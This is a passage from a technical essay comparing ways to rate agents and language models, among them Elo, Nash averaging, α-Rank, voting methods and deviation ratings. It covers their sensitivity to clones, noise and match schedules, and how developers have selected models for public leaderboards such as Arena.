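| Nash averages of A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

A's win rate against C rises by one percentage point. B's own results hardly change, but B drops from a share of first place to the equivalent of 262 Elo points below A. A plain average of log-odds would leave B where it was and move A and C by 3 or 4 points each.

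If A and C are evenly matched, chance determines which column of the table the developer sees. The developer would need 40,000 games for a true win rate of 50.5% to be two standard errors above 50%.

The continuity theorem still holds here, since the old mixture remains almost unbeatable after the jump. Balduzzi and colleagues call this continuity "quite weak". They mention a smoother approximation to the equilibrium, but it is not invariant to clones. A developer can at least detect the problem by bootstrapping the equilibrium and counting how often each agent appears in the leading group.

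### Near-clones

The theorem about clones assumes identical results, which separately measured agents almost never have. Suppose a second C joins the 99% cycle from the previous section, with the same true strength as the first but its own measured results. The equilibrium is then almost certainly unique, so by Brandl's result it contains an odd number of agents. One of the two Cs therefore gets no weight, and noise determines which one. This does little harm, because the other C gets the full weight of one third and every score stays close to zero.

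Many noisy copies can distort the ranking much more. Suppose agent A beats every other agent in a pool, and beats its closest rival, C, 55% of the time. With 200 games per pair, C finishes ahead of A by luck about 7% of the time. Now suppose the pool contains 20 checkpoints that all play like C, each with its own 200 games against A. About 75% of the time, at least one of them appears to beat A. When that happens, A no longer leads alone. A developer who knows that the checkpoints are near-copies can merge their records into 4,000 games against A, which is more than enough to show that A is better.

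*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines robustness to near-clones for the related problem of learning rewards from comparisons between language-model answers. A method is robust if, for any chosen tolerance, adding an answer similar enough to an existing one changes the rewards by less than that tolerance. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test, but a weighted version passes if preferences vary smoothly with the answers.

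Nash averaging passes a similar test when the pool has a single equilibrium, because a close enough copy then shifts the scores only slightly. But the copy may have to be extremely close if the pool is near a point where the scores jump.

Voting theorists have found the same gap between exact and approximate clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that voting rules unaffected by perfect clones are generally not protected against near-clones. In real data, though, two of these rules were often unaffected by near-clones too, and more often the closer the two candidates were to being perfect clones.

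*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives a guarantee for one useful case, a copy that does no better than the original against any opponent. Some old checkpoints fit that description. The guarantee does not cover a checkpoint that is worse overall but still beats one rival more often than its successor does.

### Four games out of 54

Nash averaging can also compare agents on fixed tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to Atari, rescaling each game's scores to lie between 0 and 1, and the human baseline tied for first. They concluded from the tie that programs had looked better than people because the benchmark contained too many games that suited programs. The result covered 20 agents known in 2018, and DeepMind's Agent57 outperformed the human baseline two years later.

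Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, applied the method to eight Atari programs and 54 games, then added a human and a random player:

| | Weights of the games | Tied for first |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, Dueling DQN |
| With the human and the random player | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, the human |

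They identify three problems with Nash averaging:

- **It discards most of the tasks.** Because it picks the hardest games for the agents, it ignored 50 of the 54.
- **It is sensitive to which agents take part.** Adding two players replaced three of the four games that counted.
- **It needs comparable scores.** Without rescaling, all the weight goes to Skiing, simply because its scores are large negative numbers.

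More games wouldn't have helped with the first problem. If a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, both sides mix the same number of options, so with eight agents, at most eight games can have weight. In both rows of the table, four agents share first place and four games have weight. The same thing happened when Lanctot and colleagues applied the method to AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. Two models tied for first, and two tasks had all the weight. A web-shopping task, the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first, had 86.5% of it.

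An example from the appendix of the 2018 paper shows why someone might still want this behaviour. Three agents take three tasks, and then the benchmark gains a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third. The last column adds the Nash averages:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four | Nash average, with or without the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
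| **A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 85.06 |
| **B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.00 |
| **C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Adding the variant reverses the order of the plain averages but doesn't change the Nash averages, even though the variant isn't an exact copy. Balduzzi and colleagues argue for Nash averaging on the grounds that a developer can include every available task and agent without worrying that redundant or easy ones will bias the result. But the same equilibrium also gives no weight to task 2, on which A does very well.

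The disagreement is partly about what a duplicate means. The method should ignore one of two similar tasks if the duplication is accidental, but not if the developer included both because that skill matters twice as much. Lanctot and colleagues want the developer to set the weights. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method removes this control, that its results are only as good as the agents and tasks in the data, and that it is a "harsh master" because its perspective is adversarial. They expect it to work best with a diverse set of agents and tasks.

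When agents play one another, every entry is a win rate, so the problem of comparable scores mostly disappears, but the other two problems remain. A developer who knows that most of an agent's future opponents will play like B can't account for this by adding copies of B to the pool.

### More than two players

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum data. When there are more players, or when the players' interests partly coincide, different equilibria can give very different payoffs, and finding even one can be intractable.

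The entropy rule also stops working. Liu and colleagues, who ranked language models with an equilibrium-based method, demonstrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| Payoff to the driver | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerves** | 0 | −1 |
| **Goes straight** | +1 | −12 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, which has the greatest entropy, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and swerving and going straight both have an expected payoff of −1/12.

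If each driver gains a second, identical way of going straight, the driver who goes straight in the first two equilibria can split that choice evenly between the copies. This raises the total entropy of each of those equilibria from 0 to 0.693. The third equilibrium's entropy rises only to 0.689, so it now has the least entropy instead of the most. The entropy rule therefore selects an equilibrium in which one driver always swerves, and the ratings change even though the copies add nothing new to the game. For the driver who always swerves, swerving is now worth −1 and going straight −12.

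### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace the equilibrium with a simulated process of evolution. For a two-player game in which both sides choose from the same pool, it works like this:

1. Start with a population of $m$ players who all use the same agent, $s$.
2. Occasionally, one player switches to another agent, $r$, chosen at random.
3. The new agent either spreads to the whole population or dies out. If $d$ is its average payoff against $s$ minus the payoff of $s$ against it, it takes over with probability

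$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha d}}{1-e^{-m\alpha d}}$$

4. These probabilities determine how often the population moves from each agent to each other agent. Rank the agents by the share of time that the population spends on each in the long run.

The parameter $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. When it is large, a newcomer almost always takes over if it is better than the current agent and almost never does if it is worse. If the two are even, the newcomer takes over with probability $1/m$.

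In games with more players, each player's role has its own population, as *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) explains, and the process moves between combinations of agents. The computing time is polynomial in the number of combinations, but that number grows quickly. With 30 agents in each of six roles, there are 729 million combinations.

α-Rank handles cycles, since the population simply keeps moving round them. With strong selection, each agent in the 99% cycle gets a third of the time. But the method isn't invariant to clones. If a second C joins, the population leaves A twice as fast, because there are now two agents that can replace it:

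| | A | B | C | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time before | 33% | 33% | 33% | – |
| Share of time after | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

B comes out on top, just as it did under Elo.

Strong selection also makes α-Rank sensitive to noise, because the shares then depend only on which agent in each pair has the advantage. In the example at the start of this section, the three agents have equal shares when C is slightly ahead of A, but A gets 100% once it is slightly ahead of C. Weaker selection smooths out this jump, but then the shares depend on the chosen value of $\alpha$.

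Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* that evaluations with Elo or α-Rank typically treat match results as exact, even though they come from noisy simulations. They derive how many games are enough to rank the agents with a given confidence, with closely matched pairs needing the most, and propose algorithms that choose which pairs should play next.

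Some close pairs do not affect the ranking, however. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) therefore proposes choosing the match expected to reveal the most about the final ranking.

### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores. These rankings need no rescaling, and any voting method can combine them. When agents play one another, each game counts as a vote for the agent that finished higher.

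They favour *maximal lotteries*, a voting method from the 1960s. Let $N(x,y)$ be the number of votes that place $x$ above $y$, and take the margin $N(x,y)-N(y,x)$ as the payoff in a two-player game. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium mixture of this game. If every pair of agents has played equally often, the margins are proportional to $p_{xy}-\tfrac12$, so the method is the same as the variant of Nash averaging that guarantees winning at least half the games. If some pairs have played more often, their margins count for more, which the developer can correct by dividing each margin by the number of games that pair played.

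If one agent beats every other agent in a majority of votes (a *Condorcet winner*), the lottery always chooses it. Adding cloned agents doesn't change the outcome for the others. To rank the whole pool, Lanctot and colleagues repeatedly remove the winners and solve the game again, as in Nash clustering. This ranks the agents below the top, which Nash averaging does badly when a single agent holds all the weight.

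On the eight Atari programs, all nine voting methods compared put Rainbow first. Adding the human and the random player hardly changed the programs' order. This stability is an advantage over Nash averaging, but the two approaches also measure different things. Rainbow did better than each rival on most games, but it could still have a serious weakness on a few.

Voting methods also ignore the margin of victory within each task, as Marris and colleagues note. An agent that narrowly beats its rival at 28 of 54 games and fails completely at the other 26 still ranks higher. Duplicate tasks count as extra votes. Lanctot and colleagues consider this a useful way to set priorities, but Liu and colleagues consider it a weakness for benchmarks that accept questions from anyone.

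*Soft Condorcet Optimization* looks for the ranking that disagrees with the fewest recorded comparisons. Finding it exactly is the Kemeny–Young voting method, which is NP-hard. Even 16 agents have about $2.1\times10^{13}$ possible orders. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) instead gives each agent a rating $r$ and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\sum_{a\text{ beat }b}\frac{1}{1+e^{(r_a-r_b)/\tau}}$$

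where a small $\tau$ makes each term close to 1 if the ratings put the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 if they don't. No single comparison can cost more than 1, whereas Elo's logistic loss keeps growing with the size of the error. This difference allows Soft Condorcet Optimization to guarantee that a Condorcet winner gets the top rating. It therefore puts A first in the earlier pool where A narrowly beats both rivals but Elo favours B.

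However, choosing the order that contradicts the fewest typical results is sensitive to clones. In the 99% cycle, three orders of the agents tie, with one contradiction each. Adding a second C breaks the tie. Putting either C ahead of B, or A ahead of the Cs, now leads to at least two contradictions, while the order B, C, C, A contradicts only A's win over B. The copy therefore puts B first again.

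Across 865 sets of votes, the approximation's average distance from the exact Kemeny–Young ranking was between 0 and 4.3% of the maximum possible. It also did best on held-out games when ranking 52,958 people from 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. α-Rank or a seven-player equilibrium would need a table of about $10^{34}$ payoffs for that data. Li and colleagues use α-Rank to order their programs within each game and Soft Condorcet Optimization to merge those orders into one.

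Maximal lotteries and Nash averaging also took part in the 2026 test by Lanctot and colleagues of how quickly different methods find the top three agents. The average errors were:

| | Invented data | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

Noise causes only part of Nash averaging's large errors. The comparison measures error as distance from a consensus ranking that counts every task equally, and Nash averaging would not produce that ranking even from perfect data.

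### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues extend clone invariance to any number of players. Instead of having each player mix independently, they imagine a mediator who draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a joint distribution $\sigma$. If player $p$ ignores the mediator and always picks agent $a'$, the expected gain is

$$\delta_p(a')=\sum_a\sigma(a)\left[G_p(a',a_{-p})-G_p(a)\right]$$

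where $G_p$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-p}$ stands for everyone else's choices. If no such gain is positive, $\sigma$ is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. The algorithm pushes these gains as low as it can:

1. Find the distribution $\sigma$ that makes the largest gain, over all players and all agents without a rating, as small as possible. This is a linear program.
2. Some gains can't go any lower without raising the largest one. Make each of these the rating of its agent, and hold it fixed from then on.
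3. Repeat for the remaining agents until all of them have a rating.

Every round fixes at least one rating, so the number of rounds is at most the number of agents summed over all players. Ratings are never positive, and a player could switch to an agent with a rating of zero without losing anything.

Several distributions may solve the linear program, but they all give the same ratings, so there is no need to choose one by its entropy. Marris and colleagues use this to prove clone invariance. Adding a clone duplicates an existing constraint and creates new ways to divide the old probabilities, but neither changes which gains are possible.

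Deviation ratings also avoid the problem with Nash averaging described in the previous section, where copying A changed the scores of C and D. Their deviation ratings are −1.30 with or without the copy. But in a two-player zero-sum game with only one equilibrium, deviation ratings equal the Nash averages, so they jump at the same point in the example with $\varepsilon$.

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks for language models. They used a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks the task, earning more when the two models' scores are further apart. Elo produced an ordinary ranking, but deviation ratings placed four models in a tie for first: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. These models had different strengths, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini.

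Another experiment used deviation ratings as a fitness measure. Each player had eight random strategies, and in each round new random ones replaced the lowest-rated quarter. Selecting by deviation ratings brought the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game in both a zero-sum game and one that wasn't zero-sum, while selecting by plain averages did so only in the zero-sum game. Average payoffs did not improve, so this is evidence about how hard the populations were to exploit, not how much they won.

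### An entropy that recognises similar agents

Liu and colleagues keep the idea of choosing an equilibrium by entropy, but change the entropy. They first measure how similar two options are:

$$K_{ab}=\exp\left(-\frac{D_{ab}}{(2s)^2}\right)$$

Here $D_{ab}$ is the average squared difference between the payoffs of $a$ and $b$ over everything the other players might do, and $s$ sets how different two options can be and still count as similar. Exact clones have a similarity of 1. With the setting that the researchers used, and if all other options are clearly different, their *affinity entropy* becomes

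$$H=1-\sum_g w_g^2$$

where $w_g$ is the total weight of a group of clones. If a player can choose between A and three copies of B, ordinary entropy is greatest when B's style has three quarters of the weight. Affinity entropy is greatest when each style has half.

From that even spread, the algorithm gradually makes the players respond more sharply to their payoffs until they reach an equilibrium. Each option's rating is what a player would gain by switching to it. The starting point matters because these games can have many equilibria. The game for 17 language models and 500 prompts had at least 80 equilibria in which no player randomised, and the researchers found 128 mixed equilibria that all led to different ratings. Their method chose the one of those 128 that was least risky for players who can't be sure which equilibrium the others will play.

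The proof of invariance covers only exact clones. To test near-clones, Liu and colleagues added up to 1,000 copies of unfavourable prompts and changed the payoffs by random amounts of up to 0.01. The rankings from their method changed only gradually, while Elo's became increasingly skewed. This stability probably came from the equilibrium itself rather than the new entropy. With the published value of $s$, two such copies have a similarity of about $e^{-17}$, so the entropy treats them as unrelated prompts. The test also gives little evidence about the larger errors that come from 200 games per pair.

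The method is also expensive in comparisons. Eight judgments for every pair of models on every prompt came to 544,000.

### Comparing the methods

In the table, P marks proved entries, including those that follow from a counterexample in this section or an earlier one. O marks entries that researchers have only observed in experiments. Unmarked entries follow directly from what the method computes.

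Every method here whose output is unaffected by clones can also change sharply after a small change in the results. Elo or Soft Condorcet Optimization is the safer choice when there are few games per pair and little copying, because noise is then a greater danger than clones. Clones are the greater danger when the pool is full of copied checkpoints and each pair has played thousands of games.

| | Handles cycles | Ignores clones | Predicts single games | More than two players | Stable under noise | Cost |
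|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elo** | No (P) | No (P) | Yes (O) | Only by splitting games into pairs | Yes (O) | One rating per agent |
| **Nash averaging** | Yes (P) | Exact clones, if there is one equilibrium (P) | No | No | Can jump (P) | Results for all pairs, a linear program and an entropy step |
| **α-Rank** | Yes (P) | No (P) | No | Yes (P) | Can jump (P) | Results for all combinations of agents |
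| **Maximal lotteries** | Yes (P) | Cloned agents (P), but not cloned tasks | No | Yes, from finishing orders | Can jump (P) | Results for all pairs and a linear program |
| **Soft Condorcet Optimization** | No, it puts them in an order | No (P) | Finishing orders only (O) | Yes, from finishing orders | Yes (O) | One rating per agent |
| **Deviation ratings** | Yes (P) | Exact clones (P) | No | Yes (P) | Can jump (P) | Results for all combinations and many linear programs |
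| **Affinity-entropy equilibrium** | Yes (P) | Exact clones (P), some near-clones (O) | No | Yes | Can jump (P), but tolerated very small errors (O) | Results for all combinations and a slow search for the equilibrium |

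## What top-rated agents have been selected for

A developer who picks one of these methods also decides what kind of agent will win. An agent comes first under Elo by scoring well on average against the opponents it played. It passes a gate like AlphaGo Zero's by beating a single opponent, the current best checkpoint. It has to at least break even against the pool's hardest mixture of agents to come first under Nash averaging.

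### Three champions from one pool

These can be three different agents, even in a pool without cycles. Suppose a training run produces checkpoints A, B, C and D, in that order, with these win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 10% | 48% | 46% | 34.7% |
| **B** | 90% | – | 40% | 46% | 58.7% |
| **C** | 52% | 60% | – | 46% | 52.7% |
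| **D** | 54% | 54% | 54% | – | 54.0% |

D beats everyone, C beats B and A, and B beats A, so the pool is transitive.

If every pair plays equally often, fitted Elo ratings follow the row totals:

$$\begin{aligned}B&:\ 0.90+0.40+0.46=1.76\\ D&:\ 0.54+0.54+0.54=1.62\\ C&:\ 0.52+0.60+0.46=1.58\\ A&:\ 0.10+0.48+0.46=1.04\end{aligned}$$

With A's rating set to zero, the Elo ratings are 129 for B, 104 for D and 97 for C. B ranks first even though it loses to both C and D more often than not.

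Suppose the developer uses a gate with a 55% threshold and enough games to measure each win rate exactly. B replaces A after winning 90% of their games, and C replaces B after winning 60%. D wins only 54% against C, so C stays.

Nash averaging ranks D first. D's log-odds of beating each rival are $\ln(0.54/0.46)=0.16$, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on D. The other three agents each score −0.16.

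B is top-rated because it beats A heavily, C because it counters B, and D because it has no bad match-ups, though it has no very good ones either. Which is the best choice depends on the opponents the agent will face later. Against opponents that play like A, B is by far the best.

The first two results also depend on the pool's history. If the run had produced D first, no later checkpoint would have reached 55% against it, and the gate would have kept D. In the order A, C, B, D, the gate ends with B. Elo's champion changes if the developer retires A as obsolete. The totals are then 0.86 for B, 1.06 for C and 1.08 for D, so B drops from first place to last even though its play hasn't changed.

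Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Lanctot and colleagues, who treat evaluation as voting, cite a 1978 result by Young and Levenglick that no deterministic voting rule can meet two reasonable demands at once. The first is that an agent that beats every rival head to head should always win. The second is that if two separate batches of results agree on a winner, combining them should not change it.

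### How the schedule changes the champion

Retiring A changes who plays whom, which can change the ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that for any fixed schedule that connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which Elo's expected changes are zero. They also prove that at least two schedules lead to different ratings unless rating differences reproduce every win probability exactly.

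Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone. The rating gap between two agents that play each other then settles at the log-odds of their match-up, and all other gaps follow by addition. Take the earlier cycle in which A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. In Elo points, those match-ups are worth 241, 147 and 70. Leaving out one pairing at a time gives:

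| Pairs that play | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | **388** | 147 | 0 |
| B–C and C–A | 0 | **218** | 70 |
| C–A and A–B | 241 | 0 | **311** |

Each agent comes first under one of the three schedules. Real schedules are rarely this sparse, but a matchmaker that favours similar ratings can come close, since it assigns most games to a few pairs. Hamilton and colleagues add that their result helps explain why ratings may never settle when the matchmaker chooses pairs by their current ratings. The schedule then keeps changing along with the ratings.

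### The soccer tournament

In Liu and colleagues' soccer tournament among ten teams, Elo ratings didn't match the head-to-head results. Three of the teams seemed to form a cycle in which A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B usually avoided losing to C, and C usually avoided losing to A.

B had the highest Elo rating, 1084, followed by C with 1069. A was fifth with 1016. The 68-point gap implies B should score about 60% against A (the paper gives 62%), but B won only 40.3% of their matches. A developer who kept only the four highest-rated teams would have discarded A, which B usually failed to beat.

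The Nash weights are better evidence for the cycle than the published percentages, which include draws. Nash averaging gave positive weight to these three teams and no others, which can only happen if they form a cycle or tie exactly in the matrix it used.

The researchers then used A, B and C as fixed opponents, weighted by their Nash weights, to compare several versions of their training method. They also ran a separate tournament of 50,000 matches among the best teams from five training populations. The version with the highest Elo in that tournament had a network with memory and estimated the value of each kind of reward separately. Against the three fixed teams, a version without the separate estimates ended up ahead of it.

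Scoring can't explain much of this disagreement. The test against the fixed teams used goal difference, but a match ends at the first goal, so the average goal difference is the share of wins minus the share of losses. The opponents differed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the training population was less diverse than the three evaluators. They also found that giving the agent's policy a memory seemed to worsen its results against the evaluators, and suggest that such agents may overfit to the behaviour of their own population. An agent with memory can presumably learn to recognise its regular opponents' habits during a match, which doesn't help against unfamiliar ones.

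Both explanations are plausible, but the soccer study didn't test them by varying the diversity of the population.

### Specialisation to the pool

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did vary it. They trained populations of different sizes on four games and measured diversity as the chance that two agents from the same population choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more diverse in all four games. The researchers then had the populations play one another, so each agent met opponents it had not trained with. In a grid-based version of Capture the Flag, the ratings were:

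| Agents in the training population | Elo against other populations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 751 |
| 2 | 936 |
| 4 | 1042 |
| 8 | 1123 |
| 16 | 1145 |

The gap between the smallest and largest populations is 394 points, which corresponds to a 91% expected score. Adding a second agent accounted for nearly half of the gap, while going from 8 agents to 16 added only 22 points.

Agents from larger populations also did better with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Population size made no detectable difference in the other two games, which were about harvesting apples and navigating traffic. The risk of specialising to the pool therefore varies by game, and may be small where other players' habits matter little.

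Agents can specialise in the playing field too. In another experiment, McKee and colleagues trained Capture the Flag agents on different numbers of maps. They rated the agents once on a map that all of them had trained on and once on new maps:

| Training maps | Elo on the shared training map | Elo on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | **1245** | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
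| 10,000 | 1124 | **1369** |

The agents trained on 100 maps were 121 points ahead of those trained on 10,000 on the familiar map, but 121 points behind them on new maps. A developer who ran the tournament only on the familiar map would have picked the agents that did worse on new maps, however many games it included.

### Simulating the pursuit of Elo

Selecting by rating over and over can narrow a whole series of agents. In their 2025 paper on ranking language models, Liu and colleagues simulated this with invented models and prompts. Each model is a list of skill levels, $m_i$. Each prompt is a list of weights, $p_k$, that add up to 1 and say how much the prompt draws on each skill. On prompt $k$, model $i$ outscores model $j$ by

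$$p_k\cdot(m_i-m_j)$$

Averaging over all prompts and all opponents gives

$$U_i=\bar p\cdot(m_i-\bar m)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prompt and $\bar m$ the average model. To see which improvement raises this average fastest, differentiate with respect to the model's own skills:

$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial m_i}=\bar p$$

(Strictly, the model is also part of $\bar m$, which makes the gradient slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction.) The gradient's largest component is the one for the most common skill. Suppose three skills make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the average prompt. One unit of improvement adds 0.40 to the average if it all goes into the first skill, but only 0.33 if it is spread evenly across the three. So a developer with a fixed budget who wants the highest average should put it all into the first skill, even though that skill is only slightly more common than the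 second.

The simulation works like this:

1. Draw the starting prompts and models at random.
2. Give a batch of new candidate models random improvements, again and again, until one of them would be the top-rated model. Add that one to the pool.
3. In one setting, leave the prompts alone. In the other, also draw 64 random prompts each round and add the best one.
4. Repeat.

When Elo rates the models, the "best" prompt in step 3 is the one that separates them most, measured by the average size of $p\cdot(m_i-m_j)$ over all pairs. Benchmark designers use a similar criterion to choose prompts for comparing strong models. The researchers' equilibrium method rates both the models and the prompts.

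Over 32 trials, the average model's skills became steadily less even under Elo. Adding prompts made this worse, and the prompts narrowed too. Once the models have been competing on the first skill, they differ most in it, so prompts about that skill separate them best. Adding those prompts makes the skill more common still, which gives the next model even more reason to specialise in it.

The skills stayed diverse under the equilibrium ratings because these ratings give weight to prompts that separate the leading models. Once those models are all good at one skill, prompts that test it no longer separate them, and the weight moves to prompts that test other skills.

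This synthetic example favours specialisation because it assumes that improving one skill never helps another, and that the hundredth unit of a skill is worth as much as the first. Real training has spillovers and diminishing returns, which would both push developers back towards balance. The diversity measure also ignores the level of skill, so a model that goes from skills of (1, 1, 1) to (4, 2, 2) counts as less diverse even though it has improved at everything. Favouring the first skill may be right if it is common because people need it most, but it is a mistake if the skill is common by accident, for instance because many users submit the same puzzle.

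### Choosing a model for the leaderboard

Public leaderboards give developers a reason to maximise their ratings, though developers have other goals too. The best-known one is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena calculates scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these battles and found that some developers tested several private variants of a model and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 during the months studied. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

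Publishing the best of several scores selects partly for luck, as an earlier section explained for checkpoints. How much this matters on Arena is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size, since the luckiest of 50 equally good models would look about 14 points too strong if each had 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents.

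Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models in Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer who may publish the higher score can still get a higher rating from noise alone.

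Two variants that really did differ scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Gaps like this matter more to what the leaderboard selects, because they can persist however many new votes are collected. Arena replied that helping developers find their best model is "a good thing". That is fair as long as the model that wins the most votes is also the best one for its users.

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that was customised for human preference, rather than the standard release. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and that they had changed their policy and added the downloadable version to the site.

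Developers can go further and train on the leaderboard's own prompts. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the mix, and tested it on ArenaHard (500 difficult Arena prompts) and on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
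| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain from first to last equals about 200 Elo points against that opponent, while the exam score fell slightly. Arena points out that a language model judged these answers, not people, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ considerably. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings correlate very closely with Arena's. Arena's objection still has some merit, because a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve a lot on Arena-style prompts without improving on a general exam, but weaker evidence of how it would rank on the real leaderboard.

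Arena's prompts are also partly predictable. About 20% of the single-turn prompts that Cohere received from the site over several months were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December 2024's prompts reappeared word for word in January. The prompts also cover subjects unevenly. One published sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A developer with enough data can estimate Arena's average prompt, which corresponds to the average prompt in the simulation.

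Retiring models matters here, as it did in the invented pool. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles without an announcement. In a simulation with four models, they shifted the prompts from one kind of task to another and retired one model halfway through. The final ranking was completely different from the one produced when all four remained in the pool.

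Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows several private variants, but it marks a score from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. For early releases on the site, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. These rules address luck and substitutions like Meta's, but models are still selected for what Arena's voters like. According to the policy, reweighting the votes also keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for uneven matchups among active models, but it can't show how a retired model would do on the prompts people write now.

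A gate can also select for a narrow kind of success outside a leaderboard. In Liu and colleagues' data on 17 language models, each of the three top-ranked models gained most from comparisons with models in its own family. The researchers speculate that developers decide what to release by checking that it beats their own earlier or smaller models. Such a check would effectively be a gate, although a flagship model would also beat smaller models from the same family if it were simply better. All three top-ranked models still had weaknesses against Mistral and Llama models.

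### When relative selection tracks skill

In many pools these problems are small. If rating differences explain every result, Elo gives the same ratings under any schedule that connects the agents, and Nash averaging picks the same top agent. Results in such a pool depend on a single quality, and the top-rated agent has the most of it.

Before Liu and colleagues added duplicate prompts to their language-model comparison, their equilibrium ranking largely matched the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, equilibrium and Elo rankings should agree more often on strong agents than on middling ones. Tang and colleagues found that rating systems that predict results more accurately also tend to order pairs of players more accurately, so the earlier test on held-out games also gives some evidence about whether to trust a ranking.

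Selection within a pool can also produce abilities that are not directly rewarded. In the soccer project, the agents received rewards for scoring, running towards the ball and moving it towards the goal, but not for passing. At first they all chased the ball. As training went on, the population-based procedure, which judged agents by Elo, reduced the importance of running towards it. Teammates spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres, rare at first, became as common as interceptions over the same distance.

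To check that the passes were deliberate, the researchers set up a test. One player has the ball, two opponents stand in front, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. They ran it with an early and a late version of the same agent, counting passes and interceptions over 100 episodes for each position of the teammate:

| | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 billion steps | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
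| After 80 billion steps | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

The early agent tried to dribble past opponents regardless of where its teammate stood, while the late one looked to pass. Passing to a free teammate should help against almost any soccer team, so an agent that learned it to beat its own population could also use it against other teams. The test doesn't separate the effect of Elo selection from that of each agent's own learning, but it shows that training and selection within a pool can build a general skill.

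## When selection by rating favours harming rivals

In soccer, an interception can be worth as much as a pass, because only the result matters. In a game like this, anything that lowers the opponent's chance of winning by ten percentage points raises the agent's own chance by ten, if a draw counts as half a win. Spite therefore can't be distinguished from self-interest, because harming the rival always helps the agent by the same amount.

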